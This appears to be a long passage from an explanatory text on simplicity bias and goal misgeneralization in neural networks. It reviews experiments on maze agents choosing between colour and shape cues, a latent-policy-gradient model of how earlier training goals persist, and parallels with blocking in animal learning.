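Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network may use only one cue even when it could combine several that work. They counted a cue as simple if one straight cut could separate the two classes, and as complex if the classes alternated in bands that took several cuts to separate. In one experiment, they gave a network one simple cue and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. Scrambling all the complex cues had no effect on how well the network separated the classes, but scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to chance.

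They repeated the test with composite pictures. One class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and the other had a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit and were unaffected when the researchers swapped the photographs at random. The photographs were not too difficult to classify, since one of these networks reached 95% accuracy when it had to rely on them alone.

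The preference persisted even when the simple cue was less reliable. When the simple cue was right 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right, fully connected networks used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy on new examples. Once Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, the training set was large enough for the networks to reach 100%. Averaging the answers of several networks did not help, because they had all learned the same cue.

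These are extreme cases by design, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds widely. The Waterbirds dataset, in which landbirds usually appear against land and waterbirds against water, is a milder case. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary network correctly identified 77% of waterbirds on water but only 13% of those on land. Passing the network's visual features through part of a language model raised the second figure to 20%, so knowledge from text helped, but the network still relied on the background. The network still recognized 41% of landbirds on water, which it could hardly have done from the background alone.

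How strongly a network favors simple cues may also depend on its architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) varied a task's difficulty by lengthening a string of bits, about half of which determined the answer. Transformers handled unreliable labels better but had difficulty learning long strings. Plain fully connected networks learned the long strings better and improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

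Predictivity and availability are also harder to separate outside such controlled data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut agreed with the label more often.

### Easy cues inside the network

In the examples so far, the network could rely on the easier cue because it needed only one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on a task that required both. One output had to give the value of a single input (the easy feature), and another had to give whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in activity in the layer just before the outputs. Its share kept growing while the network was learning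 the hard feature, long after the network had mastered the easy one.

The order of learning explained part of the imbalance, which shrank but did not disappear when Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first. It disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four inputs, because a network can compute a hard feature through many intermediate steps and so spread that feature across its activity.

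A plot of the two main directions of variation in one such network shows two clean clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. The network also classified the hard feature without error, but anyone relying on the plot would conclude that it had ignored that feature. The tuning-fork test of Ritter and colleagues could mislead in the same way, because it measured shape bias by comparing encodings. Two objects can have similar encodings because they share an easy feature, even if the network's answers depend equally on a hard one.

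### Counting the cost in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and accuracy in one quantity. Imagine sending a colleague the labels for a set of pictures that the colleague already has. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels and then the information needed to correct its mistakes. A simple rule is short but may need many corrections. If the rule takes L bits and the corrections average c bits per example, the total for N examples is

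total cost = L + N × c

The theory treats a network as though it chose the rule with the lowest total. Suppose a color rule takes 20 bits and is wrong at random 10% of the time. The cost of the corrections comes from a standard formula in information theory:

c = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits per example

A shape rule takes 200 bits and is always right, so it needs no corrections. It needs 180 more bits than a texture rule at the start but 0.469 fewer bits for each example, so its total becomes smaller after 180 / 0.469 ≈ 384 examples.

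| Training examples | Color rule, 10% errors | Shape rule, no errors | Color rule, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 bits | 200 bits | 20 bits |
| 384 | 200 bits | 200 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 | 489 bits | 200 bits | 20 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,710 bits | 200 bits | 20 bits |

In the last column the color rule is perfect too, so it takes 20 bits however many examples there are, and the shape rule always takes more. The original farm is in this position, since every rewarded plant is both a crop and yellow-orange. If color is the rule that takes fewer bits for the agent, another million ripe plants will not move the agent towards crops. A few conflicting cases can change the result, but only after many examples. If the color rule failed in one case out of a hundred, its corrections would take about 0.081 bits per example, and the shape rule would have the lower total only after about 2,200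 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits. A network had to judge whether each digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's color gave an easier but less reliable clue. They estimated a rule's length from the extra prediction errors, weighted in bits, that a network made while learning it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then calculated how much data should make the network switch from color to digit shape, and trained networks on sets of different sizes to find where the switch happened. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

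More data sometimes led networks away from the intended rule. In a second version, small watermarks in the images predicted the label better than the digit did, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digit when trained on moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The watermarks would mislead them on images from a new source.

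The account also applies to the contest between the 0.8 and 0.9 cues, where Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on only 256 examples. By the same formula, using only the 0.9 cue would have saved about 0.25 bits per example compared with using only the 0.8 cue, or about 65 bits in all. The easier 0.8 cue should therefore win if the 0.9 cue takes more than 65 extra bits to learn. The account is harder to apply to the networks that stayed with a 95% cue, because Shah and colleagues did not measure how many bits their complex cues would take to learn.

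Real networks also depart from the theory near a switching point, where they use a mixture of both cues instead of changing from one to the other at once, as the theory predicts. The calculations also assume enough training to make use of the data. Paren found that, with a fixed number of training steps, a larger set of examples could slow a transformer's learning so much that it ended up less accurate than one trained on a smaller set.

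The number of bits in a rule depends on what the learner already knows. Marty and colleagues note that earlier training can store part of a complex rule in the weights, so the rest takes fewer examples to learn. This is one way to understand Hill's agents, although nobody has measured their rules in bits. An agent that already knew twenty shape words had most of what it needed to treat "dax" as another one, while an agent that knew color words had less to learn if it took "dax" to mean "black".

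## Yellow line or red line: over a thousand maze agents retrained

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, with the line's position changing from maze to maze. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Unlike the agent in their coin experiment, which could go by position, this one could go only by how the objects looked. They report that the behavior was consistent across random seeds.

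The result may arise because color is more available than shape to a network that starts from pixels. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested this explanation by training more than 1,000 agents and evaluating them in over 10 million episodes. They found that color mattered, but not in the way "prefers yellow" suggests, and that retraining with a new seed could reverse an agent's choice.

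### A fair choice between two objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first reran the original code and found that the test favored the gem. The program shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, 25 squares wide, each square is then two or three pixels across, and a thin line can vanish. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so the agent often "chose" the gem when it could not see the red line. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the yellow line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

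They redrew both objects in eight pure colors, with the red, green and blue values each set to 0 or 255. They fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares, which kept the shapes visible after shrinking, and removed dead ends so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. In the test, reaching either object ended the episode. These changes cut the training time from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which made it practical to train hundreds of agents. The first agent they trained in the new mazes still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

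### Preference and competence

An agent that reaches the gem first in half its trials might be skilled but have no preference, or it might be wandering about. To tell these apart, Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object the agent reached first and how many steps it took in 1,000 mazes it had not trained on. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average. An agent that moves at random needs about 96, because it usually bumps into one of the objects before time runs out. An even split therefore indicates a competent agent with no preference if the average is 4 steps, but an agent that has lost its skill if the average is 90.

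The average step count can mislead. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of mazes and gets stuck until the 500-step limit in the rest averages about 202 steps, which looks worse than random movement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed such cases but say they were rare.

Competent agents also step on the wrong object by accident. To measure how often, the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. An agent heading for the line touched the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that ignores the second object therefore scores about 80%, which the researchers count as full preference. The 89% in the original experiment isn't comparable, because the mazes were different and Langosco and colleagues had left out the forced crossings. A score well above 80% in the new mazes suggests the agent is steering around the other object. Some agents trained on a red line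 scored this high when the alternative was a blue or green line, perhaps because they treated those lines as walls.

### One hundred seeds and three lines

For the main experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, each for 10 million steps. The agents differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. When the researchers offered these agents a red line and a yellow gem, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, though several competent agents had no preference.

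The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups remained competent. When the line was blue, the agents went back to choosing the gem, but some lost competence.

A simple preference for yellow or for lines can't produce this pattern. In all three tests, agents chose between a yellow gem and a line of some other color. An agent that went by color should have chosen the gem every time, and one that went by shape should have chosen the line every time. But many agents switched when only the line's color changed.

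### Yellow as red plus green

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how a computer stores a picture. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. A pure yellow pixel has the value 255 in the red channel, 255 in the green and 0 in the blue. During training, an agent could therefore find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward. Against a black background, an agent that used only one of these channels could see the following test objects:

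| Objects in the maze | Visible in the red channel | Visible in the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem and red line | both | gem only |
| Yellow gem and green line | gem only | both |
| Yellow gem and blue line | gem only | gem only |

An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the gem over a red line, and one that relies on the red channel should choose the gem over a green line. Neither can see a blue line, which fits the agents' return to choosing the gem in the third test. But when both objects are visible in the channel an agent uses, the channel alone doesn't determine its choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that preferred the green line to the gem were using the green channel. The gem is just as bright in that channel, so something else must have favored the line, and its familiar shape is an obvious candidate.

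The agents disagreed much more about the green line than about the red one. The researchers suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colors are unevenly distributed across the three color channels and could make an object easier to see in one channel than another. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. The agreement between seeds in the original experiment may therefore have depended on its backgrounds and on the choice of red for the second object.

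A further test compared a green line with a red line, so shape could not affect the choice. The agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel also explains the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should tend to prefer the yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a linear model to the two preferences and got an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second.

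Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer fit. One exception was Agent-8894, named after its seed, which preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent using only the green channel would not have seen the red line and would have gone to the gem. They suggest that this agent had learned to use both the line shape and green, and gave more weight to the shape. This explanation remains a guess because they inferred the channels from the agents' choices and did not examine the inside of the networks.

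Another result is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the goal, and expected no misgeneralization. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in the red channel. An agent responding only to that brightness would have had no preference, but about half the agents pursued the line and about half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. The gem had exactly the color rewarded in training and the line had the shape, so some agents may have been pursuing the color itself and others the shape.

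"Color over shape" is thus a poor description of what many of the yellow-line agents learned. English has no word for a category such as "bright in the green channel", which includes yellow, green, white and cyan objects. People would be unlikely to form this category from examples, because they can't consciously perceive color channels separately. It is easy for the agent only because someone chose to encode its images as red, green and blue.

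### One agent in 512

White is visible in all three channels, so an agent trained on a white line has more ways to detect its goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 such agents on black backgrounds, again changing only the seed. They tested each agent on eleven pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and looked for agents with unusual preferences or episode lengths.

Only one agent in 512, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. The gem matched the rewarded color and the line matched the rewarded shape. Most of the yellow-line agents, by contrast, had chosen the color match over a red line. A yellow line is invisible in the blue channel, so an agent that relied on blue alone would also have gone to the white gem. Few competent agents can therefore have relied on blue alone.

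Two other unusual agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on over a yellow one, as though they ignored the blue channel. Another was competent in every test and had no color preference. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines but did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

Searching 22 measurements for each of 512 agents is bound to turn up some oddities. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its choices were so close to even that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed this to chance. Agent-439's preference was strong and held over 1,000 mazes, so chance in the test is not a plausible explanation. How often training produces such an agent is much less certain. One case in 512 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If the rate is 1 in 512, an experiment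 with 100 seeds has about an 18% chance of producing at least one such agent.

### The same ambiguity in other networks

Machine learning researchers call this situation underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can produce many models which do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The paper says these models can fail in different ways, whereas identically trained models should all fail in the same way if the training data favor the wrong feature.

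D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones. The spread also depended on the alteration. Brightening the images instead gave a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

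Language models can differ more sharply. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one pretrained language model, BERT, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then tested them on pairs with swapped words, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that answers yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first gets these wrong. Accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

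Larger models may vary less, at least in some skills. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reset the last layers of a language model with half a billion parameters, using 80 different seeds, and retrained it on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions. With one mixture, some runs scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. A model three times the size consistently scored around that level or above on the same mixture. This was a difference in competence, so it doesn't show that larger models agree on which cue to follow.

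The evidence for stability has a similar limit. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with up to 410 million parameters, ten seeds for each of five sizes. Accuracy was largely consistent across seeds, apart from two outlying runs of the largest size. But on the two benchmarks where individual answers were compared, agreement between seeds was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark questions were also not designed to separate cues that had gone together in training.

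Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect goal misgeneralization to appear in larger models too, but they doubt that their own explanation applies directly to them. Real images rarely contain pure colors that fill one or two channels and leave the rest empty. Their simplified mazes may also have been too uniform for the agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that learn from images to show a real preference between color and shape. Brown and Young's later maze agents tended to follow shape more than color, although each training history had only one seed.

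## Predicting what an agent will pursue from its training history

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained hundreds of agents on the same goal and changed only the random seed. In May 2026, Brown and Young changed the training history instead, and looked for a rule that uses it to predict which objects an agent will pursue in new mazes. They trained some agents on a single goal and others on one goal and then another, a small-scale version of how companies train language models in stages.

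The agents move around an 8-by-8 grid in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal is a colored shape on a random empty square. During training its color is black, red or blue and its shape is a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, which makes twelve possible goals. Some training histories also include a second object as a distractor. The agent receives the maze as a 128-by-128-pixel image, and its convolutional network has 4.8 million weights.

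Each test offers the agent two objects at once. Adding green, circles and hollow diamonds brings the number of objects to 24, which form 276 possible pairs. For each pair, Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached one object, the other or neither. Their first analysis covers 108 agents. The whole collection has 298, which gives about 82,000 combinations of agent and pair.

### From choices to scores

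To summarize an agent's choices, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as chess federations do with players. If object A has the score V_A and object B has V_B, the agent should choose A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A leads object B by 200 points, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time. If B leads C by 200 points, then A leads C by 400, and the agent should choose A over C 91% of the time. The scores therefore work only if the agent's choices are consistent. No set of scores fits an agent that strongly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

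Reaching neither object counts as a third option, and Brown and Young set its score to zero. The agent would more often leave an object alone than reach it if the object's score is negative. Economists and machine learning researchers use the same formula with natural logarithms, which gives P = σ(V_A − V_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They call an agent that follows it Boltzmann-rational. Such an agent usually takes the option it values more, and makes more mistakes when the values are close.

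Brown and Young tested the scores by fitting them to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicting the rest. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, in which the agent's two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Training did not require the agent's preferences to be this consistent. An agent trained on a red cross never had to choose between a blue ring and a green plus sign, and it would have earned the same reward if it had preferred one such object to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

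### Strong features and weak ones

Averaging the scores of all objects with a given color or shape gives a score for that feature. Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than color did. The cross was the most salient feature, meaning that agents trained on a cross generalized to other crosses especially strongly. Agents trained on black goals chose by shape, and black was the least salient feature, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

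Individual shapes can reverse the general pattern. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Saying that these agents have a shape bias would hide this difference. Every object had to fit into 16 by 16 pixels, so the ranking may also depend on how recognizable particular shapes are at that size. Langosco's agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, but its preference for color doesn't contradict the later result because the objects, maze and network were different.

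Training on one feature could also change the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. In the model they later fitted to the choices, training on a diamond raises the value of circles and lowers the value of rings. Diamonds and circles might seem related to a person because both are solid, compact shapes, but the model shows only that the agents treated them as related.

### What an earlier goal leaves behind

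Agents trained in two stages kept some preferences from the first stage. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to pursue crosses but kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have these preferences. Brown and Young call this value persistence. They found it across the two-stage histories by comparing agents whose first goals differed in one feature. For example, blue objects scored much higher at the end of training if the first goal had been blue than if it had been another color.

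When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained extra value and the new feature gained less. An agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young call the first effect value strengthening and the second value inhibition.

Because of these effects, reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change what the agent preferred, but order had no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common. Agents trained on goals with more colors and shapes also pursued more of the test objects, although most objects still scored below zero on average.

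The reward during training gives a hint of what happens when the goal changes. It usually dropped sharply and then recovered quickly. In some training histories it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

### Latent policy gradients

A network with 4.8 million weights is too large to follow by hand. Brown and Young therefore simulate each agent's training with ten numbers, one for each of the four colors and six shapes, in a method they call latent policy gradients. "Latent" means that the ten numbers are hidden variables, which an observer can infer only from choices. The value of an object is

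V = φ · Sw

φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that describes the object, with a 1 for its color and a 1 for its shape. w is the list of ten latent numbers, and it changes during training. S, the saliency matrix, is a fixed grid of numbers that turns w into a value for each feature. An entry on the diagonal of S controls how easily one feature gains value, and entries off the diagonal let training on one feature affect another. To get V, the model adds the value of the object's color to the value of its shape.

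The simulated agent then trains. With only the goal in the maze, it pursues the goal with probability p = σ(V) and otherwise does nothing. Training changes w so as to increase

J = p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to pursue the goal or ignore it. Without this term V would rise forever, because p can approach 1 but never reach it. The number τ sets how much randomness remains, and so how effectively the simulated agent pursues its goal.

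The chain rule gives the direction of each update in three factors. Since (1 − p)/p equals e^(−V), the derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τV. The derivative of p with respect to V is p(1 − p), and the derivative of V with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplied together, they give

∇J = (1 − τV) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

Learning stops when V = 1/τ because the first factor is then zero. The last factor is a direction that stays constant throughout the stage, so w moves in a straight line until the goal's value reaches 1/τ.

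The values of w for which φ · Sw = 1/τ form a flat surface in ten-dimensional space, perpendicular to the direction Sᵀφ. Training on a goal therefore moves w to the nearest point on that goal's surface, an operation called projection. A second stage then projects w onto the surface for the second goal. Each stage makes the smallest change to w that gives the current goal its full value, so the effects of earlier stages can remain. The simulation takes only 100 steps per stage and may stop slightly short of the surface.

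With a distractor present, the simulated agent can go for the goal, go for the distractor or do nothing. Each update adds value to the goal's features and subtracts it from the distractor's. If both objects are red, these changes partly cancel for red. If S is diagonal, red's net gain is proportional to the probability of doing nothing. Once the agent reliably goes for one object or the other, red gains almost nothing and the updates mainly change the values of the shapes. A distractor of the same color as the goal thus gives the agent evidence against a color category, as the distinguishing situations of Abdel Sadek and colleagues do.

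### A worked example

This example has three features, in the order red, cross, ring. The matrix S is diagonal with entries 0.5, 1 and 1, so red is less salient than either shape. We set 1/τ to 4 and start w at zero. Other colors never occur in training, so their value is 0.

The agent first trains on a red cross, for which φ = (1, 1, 0) and Sᵀφ = (0.5, 1, 0). The squared length of Sᵀφ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so w must move by 4/1.25 = 3.2 times that vector, which takes it to (1.6, 3.2, 0). Multiplying w by S gives values of 0.8 for red, 3.2 for cross and 0 for ring, which add up to the required 4. The cross has twice red's saliency but gains four times as much value, because a feature's share depends on the square of its entry in S.

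In a cue-conflict test, a blue cross is now worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8, so the agent chooses the cross with probability σ(3.2 − 0.8) = σ(2.4) = 0.92.

The same agent then trains on a red ring. The ring starts out worth 0.8, because it is red, and its value must rise by another 3.2. Red gains a fifth of this, 0.64, and the ring shape gains the remaining 2.56. The values of red, cross and ring are now 1.44, 3.2 and 2.56. The table shows other histories for comparison.

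| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.80 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.44 | 3.20 | 2.56 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.44 | 2.56 | 3.20 |
| Both goals at once | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The two-stage agent shows persistence because it still values crosses at 3.2, while an agent trained only on the red ring values them at 0. The two-stage agent also values red more (1.44 instead of 0.8), because both of its goals were red, and rings less (2.56 instead of 3.2), because red already contributed part of the red ring's value when the second stage began. Both agents value the red ring at 4, so they would perform identically on the last training task.

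The two-stage agent even values its old goal more than its current one. A red cross is worth 1.44 + 3.2 = 4.64 to it, and the red ring is worth 4, so it would choose the cross 65% of the time. If it had trained on the goals in the opposite order, it would choose the ring 65% of the time. If the first goal had been a blue cross, order would have made no difference, because the two goals would have shared no features and neither stage would have changed the values of the other's features. Brown and Young's real agents behaved in much the same way.

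If training kept alternating between the red cross and the red ring, the values would approach those in the last row of the table. This procedure is called alternating projections. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyzes it for a linear model that learns several tasks in turn, measuring forgetting as the model's error on earlier tasks after training on later ones. If the model cycles k times through T tasks described by d numbers each, forgetting is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and d/k. But the model can take arbitrarily long to reach the solution that joint training would give. The order in which an agent met its training goals might therefore keep affecting its choices elsewhere long after it performs well on all of them.

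### How well the model predicts

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents: 55 in S, one for τ and one for the starting value of w. A program simulates every training history, compares the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a fully trained goal is worth about 1.43, and the simulated agent pursues it 81% of the time when the alternative is doing nothing. The starting value is slightly negative, so an untrained agent has a mild tendency to do nothing.

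The fitted S also reproduces the difference between the cross and the diamond. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives a blue cross about 63% of the goal's value and a red ring about 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond about 42% and a red ring about 47%, so color slightly outweighs shape.

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler or altered versions of it. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted frequencies of the three outcomes are from the observed ones, so a perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. The middle column gives the loss on two-stage agents for models fitted only to single-stage agents. The last column gives the share of pairs, excluding near-ties, in which the model picked the right object.

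| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-stage agents | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.1534 | 0.2018 | 87.1% |
| Adds terms for pairs of features | 0.1605 | 0.2009 | 85.6% |
| No effects between features | 0.1765 | 0.2069 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | none |

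Agents clearly retain something from their first stage, since the model that uses only the last stage does much worse. The order of the stages matters far less. In cross-validation on agents the model was not fitted to, the full model has a loss of 0.1532 and the order-blind version 0.1554, a difference smaller than the standard error of either. The worked example suggests that they are so close because training on both goals at once leaves the agent valuing red, crosses and rings in roughly the same proportions as training on them in turn. The last stage alone would put the value of crosses at zero. The average loss also includes many agents for whom order should hardly matter, because they trained on one goal or on two unrelated ones.

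The middle column gives a cleaner comparison. The full and order-blind models are identical for single-stage agents, so fitting them to those agents should give the same S and τ. They differ only in how they handle a second stage, where the full model is clearly better. When Brown and Young fit the order-blind model to all the agents, changes in S can offset some of its error.

The percentages in the last column partly reflect how well a model predicts whether an agent reaches either object. When Brown and Young leave out the episodes that ended with neither object, the full model correctly predicts the preferred object in 79.0% of pairs, the order-blind model in 78.6%, and the model that uses only the last stage in 71.7%.

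A model that gave each agent its own value for each feature and added these values up could achieve a loss of 0.1247 at best. Latent policy gradients close 89% of the gap in loss between predicting equal chances and this limit, without fitting any parameters to individual agents.

### Blocking in animals

Brown and Young point out that their model strongly resembles a theory of animal learning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. The theory concerns Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts an event such as food or a shock. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, give its central equation as

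ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T)

ΔV_A is the change in the strength of signal A on one trial, α depends on how salient the signal is, and β depends on the event. λ is the most strength that the event can support. V_T is the combined strength of all the signals present. Comparing λ with V_T was the new idea, since earlier theories had compared it with the strength of A alone. In latent policy gradients, 1/τ corresponds to λ and the goal's total value to V_T. The extra factor p(1 − p) changes the speed of learning but not where it ends.

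The equation explains blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. Kamin gave rats a shock after one signal until they learned that the signal predicted it, then presented that signal together with a new one and gave the same shock. The rats learned very little about the new signal. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes Kamin's intuition that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it surprises them, and the rats already expected the shock after the old signal. The paper also describes overshadowing, in which an animal learns two signals together from the start and the more salient one gains most of the associative strength.

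In the worked example, the cross overshadows red in the first stage, and red partly blocks the ring in the second. The blocking is only partial because red never occurred alone, so its value had reached just 0.8 of a possible 4. If the agent could have trained on redness by itself until its value reached 4, the ring would have gained nothing, even though it is the more salient feature. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* illustrates the same effect with an imagined squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by a tree's shape in a season when the tree has no smell. When the smell returns, the squirrel has little reason to learn about it, although smell is the more noticeable cue.

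Blocking is less dependable in animals and people than the equation implies. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* cites a group that failed to find it in 15 experiments, and a reply that newer theories predict weak blocking or none when the signals are similar or belong to the same sense. An agent sees colors and shapes in the same image, so if it learned as animals do, those theories would predict little blocking between them. Value inhibition nevertheless appeared clearly in the agents, which is a reason to treat them as following the simpler equation and to be careful about extending the result to animals.

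In another theory, proposed by Nicholas Mackintosh and reviewed by Pearce and Bouton, salience can change because animals pay more attention to whatever has been the best predictor. Some of the evidence comes from animals that learn to go by color and are then given a new task with new colors and patterns. They learn it faster if color still matters. Pearce and Bouton consider the evidence for the theory as a whole contradictory. Latent policy gradients keep S fixed during training, so they can't represent an agent learning to attend to color in general, as the "dax" agents seem to have done when they learned color words.

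### Gradient starvation

Neural networks show a form of overshadowing, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called gradient starvation. The paper described an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs in which light intensity also indicated the class. The network learned the light intensity and little else, even though the pictures still had whiskers and outlines.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happens in classifiers. Once a network can classify an example correctly from one feature, that example contributes very little to further changes in the weights, so the network gets too little signal to learn any other useful features in it. Learning slowed in the one-unit network on the farm for the same reason, as its probability of touching ripe wheat approached 1.

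They showed the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did several standard methods for reducing overfitting.

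In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two interacting features of unequal strength. Latent policy gradients have the same property. In the worked example, if red's entry in S rises from 0.5 to 1, training on a red cross leaves the cross with a value of 2 instead of 3.2, although nothing about the cross has changed.

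Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes a network for very large outputs instead of large weights. This limits how much the network relies on the strong feature, and in the example with the points it restored the curved boundary. On the farm, it might leave the agent using several features, but it would not identify which one the farmer meant.

The phrase has since gained a second meaning in reinforcement learning. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for what happens when a language model learns by comparing several attempts at a problem, but all of them pass or all fail. The model learns nothing from those attempts because they all get the same reward.

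### How much depends on the path

Brown and Young conclude that what an agent values is path dependent. The essay *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training process. Where it is high, small changes in training can greatly alter what a model does in new situations, and intervening early can be especially effective. The details of training include the goals an agent trains on, their order, and the random seed. In these experiments, the choice of goals matters a great deal. Their order matters less, and mainly when the goals overlap. The seed can matter too, as it did for the hundred yellow-line agents, but Brown and Young could not measure its effect because they trained only one agent per history.

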